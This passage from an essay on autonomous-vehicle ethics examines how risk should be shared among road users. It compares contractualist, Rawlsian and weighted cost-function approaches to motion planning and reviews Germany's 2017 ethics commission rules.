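Moving away from the cyclist cuts the total risk by about a quarter but makes the passenger's risk five times as high. Over ten million passes, cars that stay near the cyclist would kill about 30 cyclists and 3 passengers. Cars that keep further away would kill about 10 cyclists and 15 passengers, or about eight fewer people in total.

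Anyone who only wants fewer deaths will move the car away from the cyclist. The passenger might object that she now faces more danger than the cyclist, who might answer that the car created the danger. Engineers and philosophers have proposed several formulas for sharing risk in such cases, but a formula needs a moral justification, which is hard to derive from the best-known moral theories.

### Why rights and expected values fall short

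Philosophers mostly developed those theories for choices with known outcomes. In *Risk* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a traditional division of labour in which moral philosophers judge what people do when the outcomes are settled, and decision theorists then add the probabilities. On this view, chance raises no new moral questions. Keeling's defence of trolley cases relies on the same division, using the cases to fix the value of each outcome and the software to supply the probabilities.

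Hansson doubts that the plan works. He compares dropping a brick on someone from a high building with dropping one without checking whether anyone is below. The second act is less likely to kill, but the acts also differ morally because the first person is trying to hurt somebody and the second is being reckless. The difference in probability doesn't account for this difference in intent.

Theories based on rights have a different problem. Most people think they have a right not to be killed or injured. Krügel (2024) notes in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that if they also had a right that nobody ever increase their risk of injury, social life as we know it would hardly be possible. Nobody could drive, since even a careful driver might hit someone.

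The right could be limited to risks above some threshold. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 where such a threshold should be, and it is hard to see how the idea of a right could answer that question. In the example, a threshold of one in a million per pass forbids both positions, because the passenger's risk is too high in one and the cyclist's in the other. A threshold of five in a million allows both and gives no reason to prefer either. A threshold also applies regardless of why the risk is imposed. An ambulance driver and a street racer might each impose a one-in-a-million risk on a pedestrian, but only the ambulance driver has a good reason for doing so.

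Adding up expected harm avoids this difficulty, because some option always has the lowest total. But the total doesn't depend on who bears the risk. If a third position gave the cyclist a risk of 2.5 in a million and the passenger none, its total would be the same as for the position further away, so the two positions would rank equally. Krügel mentions a related complaint. Many people would give extra weight to large disasters, but on the standard calculation a 0.01% chance of 10,000 deaths is as bad as one certain death.

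Goodall saw several of these problems in his own proposal. If a car that minimises harm has to hit one of two motorcyclists, it will always hit the one wearing a helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Most people would find that unfair to him. The figure of $9.4 million is a guide to preventing deaths among people nobody can yet name. It doesn't allow someone to pay that sum and then kill a person, and rescuers don't consult it when miners are trapped underground. Goodall suggested that the value of a life should rise steeply as a death becomes more likely.

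An expected-value calculation can reasonably include fairness by counting an unequal share of risk as a harm in itself, but it then only applies a judgment about fairness that someone reached in another way.

### A fair system of risk-taking

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) tried to say where that judgment should come from. He begins with the right that seemed to forbid all driving, which is everyone's prima facie right not to be exposed to risk. A prima facie right holds unless something overrides it, and a fair system of risk-taking can override this one if it works to the advantage of the person exposed.

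Driving can meet this condition. I put you at risk when I drive and you put me at risk when you do, but we can both get to work, and an ambulance can reach either of us. Unlike a calculation of total risk, Hansson's criterion requires the system to benefit each person it exposes. Suppose a city sends all its trucks down one street, and fewer people die overall. The residents of that street still have grounds to complain if they bear the danger and get little in return.

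In his 2013 book *The Ethics of Risk*, Hansson made the criterion stricter. The practice must be persistently aimed at greater justice, and the people exposed must in effect accept the practice by using its advantages. They must also have as much influence over their exposure as everyone in a similar position can have without losing the benefits that justify the risk. This condition could be hard to meet, because a cyclist has almost no influence over the software of the cars that overtake her.

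Goodall recommended a list of Hansson's questions to people who design vehicles. One is whether the person who makes the decision benefits from other people's exposure to risk. A car manufacturer does, since it profits from selling cars that endanger cyclists, who didn't buy them. Another is whether risks and benefits are distributed fairly. Goodall imagined a car that keeps a longer gap behind vehicles that do a lot of damage in a crash, usually heavy ones. Over time, it might hit small, cheap cars more often than large ones. If poorer people own most of the small cars, they would bear more of the danger, even though engineers wrote the rule purely for safety.

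The criterion is harder to apply to the passenger in the example. A risk of 1.5 in a million works to her advantage if the alternative is a human driver who would expose her to a risk of 2 in a million, but not if the human driver would expose her to only 1 in a million. So whether the risk works to her advantage depends on what we compare the system with, and Hansson's formula doesn't specify that.

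*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by a European Commission expert group, recommends that self-driving vehicles put no category of road user at greater risk than conventional vehicles do. It applies this standard to each new model and update. If crash statistics show that cyclists suffer more than their share of harm for the time they spend on the road, cars may give them more room, provided that the total harm to other groups doesn't rise above its present level. This standard is easier to check than Hansson's criterion but weaker, because passengers as a group could become safer while some of them, perhaps those who live along truck routes, became worse off.

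Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to say which risks are acceptable, given people's rights, are still only philosophical sketches. This seems true of Hansson's criterion, which depends heavily on what counts as "fair". The criterion gives good reasons to reject some arrangements, but an engineer can't use it to work out how far from the cyclist a car should drive.

### Judging a rule before the crash or after it

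Contractualists also think that a rule must be justifiable to each person, and they have a more exact way of comparing people's objections. Contractualism is the view, associated above all with T. M. Scanlon, that an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. Each person's complaint counts separately, so a million people with mild headaches can't combine their complaints to outweigh one person's death.

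Contractualists disagree about how to assess risk because a person's complaint can be about their prospects or about what happens to them. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt, so they weight a person's complaint about a possible death by its probability. Ex post contractualists consider the people who are harmed and count a death in full, however unlikely it was.

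Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in a 2015 article, "Contractualism and Social Risk". He imagined a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give every child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick thinks that we may choose the risky vaccine, although about a thousand children will die, because it gives every child better prospects. A third vaccine would completely protect 999,000 children but certainly fail for a thousand known children with a particular genotype. Frick thinks that choosing this vaccine would be wrong, even though about the same number would die, because those thousand children have nothing to gain from it.

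An ex post contractualist would have to reject both of these vaccines, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. The same reasoning seems to rule out driving, since someone will die on the roads, and that person's complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about having to walk. Scanlon took the ex post view in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, but tried to avoid this result by arguing that a low probability of harm affects how much care we can demand of people, not how strong the victim's complaint is. He later moved towards the ex ante view.

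The two views treat the cyclist and the passenger differently. Ex ante, someone who only cycles can object that the position near her adds 2 in a million to her risk at every pass, while someone who only rides in the car can object that the position further away adds 1.2 in a million to his. The cyclist's complaint is stronger, so the car should keep further away. That rule is also safer for the many people who both cycle and ride in cars, provided they are on the bicycle in more than 37.5% of these encounters.

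Ex post, a cyclist killed under one rule and a passenger killed under the other each have a complaint, and neither complaint is stronger. A contractualist would need a further argument, perhaps that the number of deaths may break a tie, to prefer 25 deaths to 33.

Some critics think that ex ante contractualists make too much of our ignorance. Michael Otsuka has argued that when we know somebody will die, that person's complaint shouldn't count for less just because nobody can say who it will be. If it did, a car manufacturer might find its rule easier to justify if it didn't find out whom the rule endangers. Barbara Fried objects that if everybody faces the same risk, the rule with the best prospects for each person is also the rule with the fewest expected deaths. Ex ante contractualism then gives the same answer as the cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to improve on. The two views can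 still give different answers when people's exposure differs, as it does between people who mostly cycle and people who never do.

Lotteries are a harder problem for Frick. Suppose doctors could cure a common disease by performing lethal experiments on a few people chosen by lottery. Before the draw, the plan might improve everyone's chances of survival, but the experiments would still be wrong. Frick replies that a plan must be justifiable at every stage, and nobody could justify the experiment to a person whose name had been drawn.

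A rule about lane position seems to pass this test, because the car never acts against a person who is known to be about to die. A rule for emergencies might not, because if the software steers towards one particular pedestrian, the sensors have already singled him out, as the draw singles out the patient. Defenders of such a rule can answer that engineers really made the choice months earlier, when they wrote the rule and he was one pedestrian among millions. Germany's 2017 ethics commission also considered an ex ante argument. Whether the emergency rule passes depends largely on whether the test applies when engineers write the rule or when the car acts on it.

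### When nobody knows the probabilities

So far the probabilities have been given, but a real car can only estimate them. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or only partly known. Hansson points out in his *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry that, by this definition, almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, and treating it as one under risk is a simplification. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, he adds that experts have been wrong before, so a rational person should allow for the chance that they are wrong again.

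A modest error in a risk estimate can reverse the choice of lane position. The estimate of 1.5 in a million for the passenger might come from limited data on how trucks wobble. If the true figure is above 2.3 in a million, the position further from the cyclist has the higher total risk.

The precautionary principle is one response to this kind of ignorance. The best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that when serious or irreversible environmental damage is possible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against it. A reasonable suspicion of such damage can therefore be enough to justify protection.

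Hansson explains the reasoning with two kinds of error. A false positive means concluding that there is a danger when there is none, and a false negative means missing a real one. Scientists usually try hardest to avoid false positives, but an airline that suspects a serious engine defect should worry more about a false negative. It is better to delay a flight over an engine that turns out to be fine than to take off with a defective one. The same reasoning supports slowing down beside a parked van even when there is only a small chance that someone is behind it.

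The precautionary principle has a well-known weakness, stressed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a strong form, it forbids any option that might do serious harm, but often every option might, as in Davnall's case of the tarpaulin and the truck close behind. Keeping self-driving cars off the road until they are proved safe also does harm if human drivers would kill more people in the meantime. So the principle works best as advice to take measures with little downside, such as slowing slightly, and much less well as a general ban.

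Engineers can guard against a danger without knowing its probability. They often build a bridge to carry two or three times the heaviest load they expect, which also protects people against dangers that nobody predicted. Dolgov and Urmson's fixed distance from pedestrians can work the same way, because the car keeps it even when the estimated risk of passing closer is tiny. Engineers also add several barriers meant to work independently, but Hansson warns against trusting them too much. Three safety valves that each fail once in a thousand times will all fail more often than once in a billion if one fire can destroy them together. A car with three sensors has the same problem if one snowstorm can blind them all.

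### Does the language of risk only hide the trolley?

A sceptic might say that none of this avoids the trolley problem. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, observe that if a traffic situation occurs a million times, some accidents become unavoidable. In the example, a single pass at the greater distance from the cyclist has a 2.5 in a million chance of killing someone. The probability of at least one death is about 92% over a million passes and practically 100% over ten million. The engineer who sets the position knows that people will die and roughly how many of them will be cyclists. The sceptic could argue that she is therefore standing at a switch, with 33 people on one track and 25 on the other.

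The sceptic is right that a small probability of death doesn't excuse a choice. If it would be wrong to let 20 cyclists die for the sake of 12 passengers, spreading the deaths over different days doesn't make it right. Survey evidence also suggests that people see no sharp line between choices about certain deaths and choices about risks. Krügel describes experiments in which 92% of participants would turn a trolley away from five people and towards one. The share fell to 91% when the five had a 1% chance of escaping, and to 49% when they had an 80% chance.

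That last result is what one would expect if people compare expected deaths. Five people with a 20% chance of dying amount to one expected death, the same as on the other track, and the participants split almost evenly. The results were nearly the same when a car passed road workers with accident probabilities of 1% or less. This counts against Nyholm and Smids's claim that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" if they mean how people judge, but less so if they mean how people ought to judge.

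Whether the engineer's choice is a trolley case depends partly on the dispute between ex ante and ex post contractualists. If only the eventual victims matter, the choice is very close to a trolley case. If prospects matter, the two differ because the man on the side track gains nothing when the trolley turns towards him, whereas a rule may make a cyclist safer even if she is later killed under it.

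The engineer also has options that the bystander at the switch doesn't. She can make the car pass more slowly or wait until the truck has gone, which could lower both people's risk while delaying the car by a few seconds. The city can build a separate bicycle lane. And because a car can drive anywhere between the cyclist and the truck, she can shift its path by ten centimetres, look at the crash records a year later, and adjust it again.

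## How should risk be shared among people on the road?

An engineer who can shift a car's path by ten centimetres still needs a rule for choosing the direction. In 2021 Geisslinger and colleagues, engineers and ethicists at the Technical University of Munich, wrote three such rules as cost functions that a motion planner could use in every manoeuvre. They argued that each rule is seriously flawed on its own, and proposed adding the three together.

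### Three rules and their faults

Each rule starts from the risks to everyone involved, including the people in the self-driving vehicle. Rᵢ(u) is the risk to person i if the vehicle follows trajectory u, and Hᵢ(u) is the harm to that person in a collision. The rule turns these risks into one number for each trajectory, and the planner selects the trajectory with the lowest.

The total-risk principle, which the Munich papers call the Bayes principle, adds up everyone's risks:

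T(u) = Σ Rᵢ(u)

The equality principle adds up the differences in risk, taking each pair of people once:

E(u) = Σ |Rᵢ(u) − Rⱼ(u)|

The maximin principle leaves probability out and takes the worst harm that anyone could suffer:

M(u) = max Hᵢ(u)

In practice, the list contains one risk per road user rather than one per person, because the planner can't detect how many people are in another vehicle. A full minibus adds one risk, just as a cyclist does.

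The earlier example of a car between a cyclist and a truck shows how the rules differ. The risks are again invented figures per million passes. In the example, any collision kills someone, so the worst possible harm is always 1.

| Position | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | T | E | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Further away | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
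| Imagined third position | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The last two positions again have the same total risk, but the equality principle selects the one further away. The maximin principle ranks all three equally, because someone could die in each.

Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives a sharper case against relying on total risk. Suppose a car can either expose one person to a 50% chance of harm 1 and another to no risk, or expose both to a 50% chance of harm 0.6. The total risk is 0.5 in the first option and 0.6 in the second, so the total-risk principle puts all the risk on one person. Many people would rather share it. But the principle's answer isn't absurd, because someone who didn't know which of the two people she was would face a lower average risk under the first option.

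The case against the equality principle is much stronger. Geisslinger and colleagues imagine a choice between killing two people for certain and exposing one of them to a 1% chance of a trivial injury, with a harm of 0.01. A car that only minimised inequality would kill both people, because their risks would then be equal and E would be 0, whereas the small risk to one of them gives an E of 0.0001.

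The same fault appears in ordinary driving. Suppose the car is in the position further from the cyclist, and a move would raise the cyclist's risk from 1 to 1.5 while leaving the passenger's at 1.5. E would fall from 0.5 to 0, but the cyclist would be worse off and nobody would be better off. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality.

Geisslinger and colleagues argue against maximin with an example in which a car has two options. It can expose one person to a 1% chance of harm 1 and leave a group of other people unharmed, or it can inflict a harm of 0.99 on that person and the whole group for certain. Maximin requires the second option because its worst possible harm is 0.99 rather than 1, so everyone suffers a near-maximal injury, however large the group is. The equality principle also favors the second option, because everyone suffers equally.

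Geisslinger gives a milder example, which I find less damaging to maximin. The choice is between guaranteed harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people and a 50% chance of harm 1 to each.

Maximin selects the certain injuries. This makes the total slightly higher, 1.1 rather than 1.0, but many people would accept a serious injury to avoid a 50% chance of death.

### The Rawlsian algorithm

Maximin already had a defender. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls asked which rules people would accept if they had to choose them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. He thought they would make the worst-off people as well off as possible. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, applied this idea to unavoidable collisions. His algorithm works in three steps:

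- It estimates each person's probability of survival under each action.
- It finds the lowest probability under each action and selects the action for which that figure is highest.
- If actions tie, it sets the tied figures aside and compares the next lowest. If nothing separates the actions, it picks one at random.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a case in which four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. Everyone starts with a 0.99 probability of survival. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrians and each one's probability falls to 0.05. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger's falls to 0.01. The algorithm selects the option with the higher minimum probability of survival, so the car brakes and hits the pedestrians. About 3.8 people can then be expected to die, compared with about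 one if the car swerves.

If the two estimates are swapped, the car swerves, although the expected number of deaths hardly changes. So a difference of four percentage points decides who gets hit. No car can estimate survival that precisely. Geisslinger and colleagues say that current systems can't even predict whether a person will die in a crash or be seriously injured.

The algorithm also favours whoever is most likely to die, which might discourage people from protecting themselves. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replies that such dilemmas are rare and that precautions are worthwhile the rest of the time. This addresses the incentive, but not the unfairness Goodall saw in hitting the motorcyclist who wears a helmet. If the software can detect the helmet, all three Munich principles also favour hitting him. Hitting the better-protected rider gives a lower total, a smaller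 difference and a lower worst harm, so no way of weighting the three principles would protect him.

### Would people behind the veil choose maximin?

The economist John Harsanyi accepted Rawls's thought experiment but denied that it leads to maximin. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, explains the dispute with a choice between giving six people 10 units of goods each and giving one of them 120 and the others nothing. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six can expect 10 units from the equal distribution and 20 from the unequal one. Harsanyi concluded that a self-interested person would take the gamble and so choose the distribution with the highest sum.

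Leben replies that people behind the veil shouldn't know how many people get each amount. There might be five people with nothing, or five million, so nobody can calculate the odds, and the safest choice is maximin, the rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible. He withholds the numbers because he wants a procedure that gives everybody the same interests, and if people knew that only one in fifty of them was paralysed, the majority could gamble at that person's expense. He also argues that maximin leads to cooperation in games where adding up benefits doesn't.

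This argument seems stronger for societies than for collisions. The number of people on each side is one of the few facts a car's sensors can often supply, and the four pedestrians could reasonably ask why the car should ignore it.

Leben also compares how much people gain or lose, rather than how they end up. Suppose one person has a health score of 90 out of 100 and five others each have 5. One policy gives everyone 30, and a second gives the healthy person 99 and the others 10. Maximin selects the first policy when applied to final scores but the second when applied to changes, because the healthy person loses 60 points under the first and nobody loses any under the second.

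This could protect a man on the pavement from a car that swerves to save passengers who already face a head-on crash with a truck, since he has more to lose. But the answer depends on when the comparison starts, because he and the passengers were equally safe a second before the truck left its lane.

Ties cause a further difficulty. Suppose a car must kill either one pedestrian or five, and anyone it misses is safe. The worst outcome is death either way. If the algorithm sets aside every death, only survivors remain on both sides, so it picks at random. Leben calls this version Maximin+ and prefers leximin, which sets aside only one death on each side. Four deaths then remain on one side and none on the other, so the car hits the one pedestrian.

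Under leximin, the car therefore saves the larger number when the harms are exactly equal. But if each of the five would have a 1% chance of surviving a collision and the one would have no chance, the car hits the five. Since a car's estimates will almost never tie exactly, the number of people would seldom affect its choice.

### Keeling's challenges

Keeling replied to Leben in 2018 with three challenges, each based on an imagined scenario. One is that an algorithm that uses only probabilities of survival doesn't account for injuries that don't kill, so it could disable several people for life to spare one person a tiny chance of death.

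Geisslinger and colleagues answer this by estimating the probability of a collision and its severity separately. That is an improvement, but two of their three principles, T and E, then multiply the two figures together. A 50% chance of a harm of 0.02 and a 1% chance of a harm of 1 are both risks of 0.01, so T and E have the same value in both cases, and only the maximin term differs.

Keeling also objects that maximin gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off person. His argument uses an assumption from standard decision theory, the Archimedean property. Suppose that someone prefers being unharmed to breaking a leg, and prefers breaking a leg to dying. The assumption implies that she would accept some small enough chance of death to avoid a certain broken leg. Most people would accept a one-in-a-billion chance, and they take comparable chances whenever they cross a road. Someone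 who follows maximin would refuse however small the chance was, because death is the worst possible outcome. This seems a decisive objection to using maximin alone in ordinary driving, where a fatal collision is nearly always possible but very unlikely.

### Adding the principles together

Geisslinger and colleagues respond to these faults with a weighted sum:

J(u) = (a × T(u) + b × E(u) + c × M(u)) × γᵗ

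The weights a, b and c determine how much each principle counts. The sum handles the extreme cases well. The car would kill two people rather than risk a scratch only if b were about 20,000 times as large as a. With equal weights, the car would also accept the 1% chance of a harm of 1 rather than inflict a harm of 0.99 on everyone.

The second result comes from the size of the numbers, not from a majority of the principles, since equality and maximin both favour harming everyone. If the group contains 100 people, the totals are 0.01 and 99.99, a gap far too large for the other two terms to outweigh. Geisslinger and colleagues say that suitable weights can meet all of Keeling's challenges, but they don't give those weights.

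The factor γᵗ discounts a risk more the further ahead it is, where γ is at most 1 and t is the number of time steps until the risk arises. If γ is 0.95 and each step lasts a tenth of a second, a risk half a second away keeps about 77% of its weight and a risk five seconds away keeps about 8%. The rationale is that the car can usually brake or swerve to avoid a later danger. But if the estimated probability of a collision already accounts for braking and swerving, the discount counts them twice. Geisslinger later dropped the discount because it added another number to set and complicated the evaluation of risk. He instead represents each trajectory by its highest risk at any moment.

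The three terms also differ greatly in size. When the car in the first overtaking example passed close to the truck, the cyclist's risk was 0.0003 and the passenger's was 0.0008, but the cyclist's harm in a collision would have been 0.6. T is therefore 0.0011, E is 0.0005 and M is 0.6. With equal weights, maximin makes up more than 99% of the cost, so it would almost entirely determine any choice that affects the worst harm, such as how fast to pass. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a later planner that raises the harm to a power to shrink this term, uses averages for the other two, and also takes responsibility into account.

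### What could justify the sum?

Geisslinger and colleagues compare distributing risk to allocating donor organs. Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel argued in 2009 that no single principle is enough for allocating scarce medical treatment, and Geisslinger and colleagues think the same is true of risk. The comparison is imperfect because, as Geisslinger notes, the number of organs is usually fixed, whereas a car's choice of trajectory can change the total amount of risk. And even if no single principle is enough, adding several together may not be the right way to combine them. A planner could instead apply one principle first and use another to break ties. Geisslinger chose a weighted sum partly because motion planners already use one to combine other objectives.

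Leben had warned programmers against "a sampler platter of various moral intuitions and principles". He thought a machine built that way would have no general rule for settling conflicts between them. The weights settle these conflicts, but someone still has to explain why two units of equality should be worth one unit of total risk, or the reverse.

A better justification may come from a view between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. In *Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak defends relative prioritarianism, which holds that everyone's well-being matters, but that of people who are relatively worse off matters more. Part of the Munich formula works similarly. Suppose three people have risks of 1, 2 and 6 in a million, with a = 1 and b = 0.25. The total is 9 and the differences between each pair add up to 10, so this part of the formula gives 9 + 2.5 = 11.5. Counting the highest risk one and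 a half times, the middle risk once and the lowest risk half gives the same result: 9 + 2 + 0.5 = 11.5.

Adding equality to total risk therefore means giving more weight to people at higher risk. This is easier to defend than valuing equality for its own sake, although Buchak's view concerns how well people's lives go, not their risk in one manoeuvre. The maximin term doesn't fit this justification because it leaves out probability.

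The calculation also shows how large b can safely be. With three people and a = 1, the lowest risk has a weight of 1 − 2b. If b is more than 0.5, that weight becomes negative, and the car could lower its cost by moving closer to the safest person, even though this would benefit nobody. With N people, b has to stay below a/(N − 1), so a value of b that is harmless on a quiet road could cause levelling down on a crowded one. If the planner instead uses averages, dividing T by the number of people and E by the number of pairs, b only has to stay below a/2, however many people there are.

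### Who is on the list?

The equality principle also depends on which risks are counted. A self-driving car can estimate its own risk of colliding with each vehicle around it, but Geisslinger and colleagues point out that it can't calculate the risks that other vehicles pose to one another. Suppose it drives between two cars, and each possible collision carries a risk of 0.001 for both sides. The planner assigns 0.002 to its own occupants and 0.001 to each neighbour, so its occupants look worse off than they may be. In 2021, they proposed dividing the vehicle's own risk by the number of possible collisions. In his thesis, Geisslinger instead compares the risks one collision at a time.

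The same question arises when Geisslinger and colleagues return to the trolley problem and apply their formula to a self-driving vehicle that must hit either one person or five. They assume that every collision is certain and fatal and that the vehicle's occupants are safe. They leave out the difference between killing and letting die because the vehicle has no default track. Their formula would therefore treat Thomson's switch and footbridge cases alike, as both offer a choice between one death and five.

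The total risk is 1 if the vehicle hits one person and 5 if it hits five. The worst harm is 1 either way, so maximin does not distinguish the two options, though hitting the one would be better under leximin. For equality, the paper reports a tie at 5, which is correct only if the six pedestrians alone are counted. The paper's own definition also includes the self-driving vehicle, and counting one unharmed passenger breaks the tie.

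If d people out of N are certain to die and the rest are unharmed, the difference between each person who dies and each survivor is 1, so E = d × (N − d). With six people, E is 5 whether one person dies (1 × 5) or five do (5 × 1). With seven, E is 6 if one person dies (1 × 6) and 10 if five do (5 × 2).

| | Hit one person | Hit five people |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 1 | 5 |
| Equality, passenger left out | 5 | 5 |
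| Equality, passenger counted | 6 | 10 |
| Maximin | 1 | 1 |

Geisslinger and colleagues conclude that the formula favours hitting one person if total risk has any weight, and otherwise gives no answer. But if the passenger is counted, equality alone is enough to decide the case.

In another version, the five would survive with injuries rated 0.2 each, while the one would still die. The total risk is 1 either way. The worst harm is 0.2 if the vehicle hits the five and 1 if it hits the one, which favours hitting the five. Equality favours the same choice whether or not the passenger is counted. Without her, inequality is 1 if the vehicle hits the five and 5 if it hits the one, and with her it is 2 and 6.

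Counting the passenger does change the vehicle's choice if the injuries are worse. Suppose each of the five would suffer a harm of 0.6, and the three weights are equal. Without the passenger, the total is 3 + 3 + 0.6 = 6.6 for hitting the five and 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 for hitting the one, so the vehicle chooses the lower total and injures the five. With her, the totals are 3 + 6 + 0.6 = 9.6 and 1 + 6 + 1 = 8, so it kills the one. The choice changes even though the passenger is never in danger and the harm each pedestrian would suffer if hit is the same.

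## What do Germany's 2017 rules require, and what became law?

Germany already had official ethical rules for self-driving vehicles when the Munich researchers wrote their formula. In 2016 its transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a commission "to develop the necessary ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving". Dobrindt and the commission's chairman presented the 20 rules in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). Traffic Technology Today reported that the federal cabinet then adopted an action plan to implement the results.

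The commission's report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), lists 14 members. The chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The others included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the German Automobile Club, the chairman of the consumer organisations' federation, and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. Nobody on the list came from a cyclists' or pedestrians' organisation. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, led the working group on unavoidable harm.

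### Rules for everyday driving

Rule 2 makes a "positive balance of risks" a condition for licensing self-driving systems. They must be expected to do less harm than human drivers, which is hard to prove. The same rule gives the protection of individuals priority over "all other utilitarian considerations", and the two demands can conflict. Suppose that 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists die in a year with human drivers, and that 35 occupants and 25 cyclists would die with self-driving ones. Total deaths fall from 100 to 60, so the balance is positive, but cyclists are in more danger. Hölzer warns that a system that minimises the number of crashes can move danger from vehicle occupants to vulnerable road users in this way.

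Rule 5 comes closest to an ethics of risk. It requires vehicles to drive defensively and anticipate danger, "posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users", so that dilemmas don't arise. The commission listed ways to achieve this, including better sensors and brakes, signals that warn people at risk, "intelligent" roads, and keeping vehicles to surroundings they can handle.

Under this rule, a car should slow down near a parked van before anyone steps out. In the earlier example of the cyclist and the truck, the rule favours moving away from the cyclist, but it sets no limit on the extra risk to the passenger. The commission can't have meant "as little risk as possible" literally, because that would rule out driving, and rule 1 lists greater mobility as one of the purposes of the technology. The rule therefore leaves open how much delay is acceptable to reduce risk.

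Under Rule 7, when an accident is unavoidable, the vehicle must, as far as the technology allows, accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. If a car could avoid a dog only by braking so hard that a motorcyclist behind would crash into the car, it should hit the dog. The commission ranked highly developed animals above ordinary property, so the car should damage a fence to spare the dog if no person would get hurt.

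The commission discussed an objection to this ranking. Damage to property can also injure people, for instance if a road tanker spills its oil or a city loses its electricity. No car can work out all such consequences, so the commission preferred a simple rule that engineers could implement and that would prevent the most accidents.

Small probabilities are a harder problem. The commission wrote that human life has "unconditional priority" over property when harm is unavoidable. A car that followed this strictly would wreck a parked car to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring someone. Goodall's objection that strict rankings handle chance badly applies here too. A sensible engineer would ignore such tiny chances, but would need a threshold for doing so, which rule 7 doesn't provide.

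### Choosing between lives

Rule 8 covers "genuine" dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The commission thought the right decision depends on the specific situation, including how the people involved behave. It concluded that nobody can standardise these decisions or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.

Part of the commission's reasoning comes from criminal law. German lawyers distinguish between whether an act was unlawful and whether the person who did it was culpable. The commission cites the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel, who in 1951, 16 years before Foot's article on the tram driver, imagined a runaway freight wagon heading for a passenger train. A railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel wanted to know whether the official was culpable.

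The commission took a similar approach to a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others. The driver acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court decides afterwards whether the driver is culpable, considering the special circumstances. Its decision may excuse the driver, but it doesn't establish that other drivers should do the same, so an engineer can't simply turn it into a program.

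The commission also worried about who would make the decision. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving off a cliff. A human driver could choose to risk his own life. If a programmer has already made the choice, even correctly, someone else has decided whether the driver dies. The state might also prescribe the "correct" choice for everybody. The commission only said that people should view such a development critically, whereas Millar's answer to his tunnel problem was to let the passenger choose.

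The weakness of rule 8 is that a car in a dilemma will do something anyway. The commission recommended that an independent public agency collect the lessons of such accidents. Those lessons would help engineers prevent similar accidents, but engineers would still have to decide what the car does when a dilemma occurs.

Rule 9 answers part of this question. It has four parts:

- The vehicle may not distinguish between people by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
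- Nobody may offset victims against one another, that is, weigh some people's lives against those of others.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of mobility may not sacrifice people who aren't involved.

The ban on personal features rules out many of the choices in the Moral Machine survey. It also makes estimates of harm to older people less accurate, because they tend to suffer worse injuries in the same crash and the planner must ignore their age.

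The ban on offsetting is hard to reconcile with the permission to reduce injuries. If a car must hit either one person or five, hitting the one reduces injuries but looks like offsetting. The commission tried to explain the difference in section 1.6 of its report, starting from a court judgment about hijacked aircraft.

### The hijacked aircraft and the vaccine

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone intended to use it to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court declared this power void in 2006, partly because it found that the federal state had no authority to pass such a law (*Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void*, 2006).

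The other reason matters more for cars. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) held that the power violated the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity insofar as it affected innocent people on board. The commission wrote that shooting them down to save others would degrade them to a "mere instrument". It acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute this position but thought lawmakers should follow it.

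The commission then argued that programming a car is a different case:

1. The state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. In the aircraft case and in trolley cases, it is clear at the time of the decision who those people are.
2. When engineers write a program, nobody knows whom it will hurt. They can only forecast probabilities.
3. If the program reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure", it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including the interest of those who will later die.
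4. A program that minimises the number of people injured or killed could therefore be compatible with human dignity, which Article 1(1) of Germany's constitution protects.

The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but it lowers the overall risk, and nobody knows in advance who those few will be.

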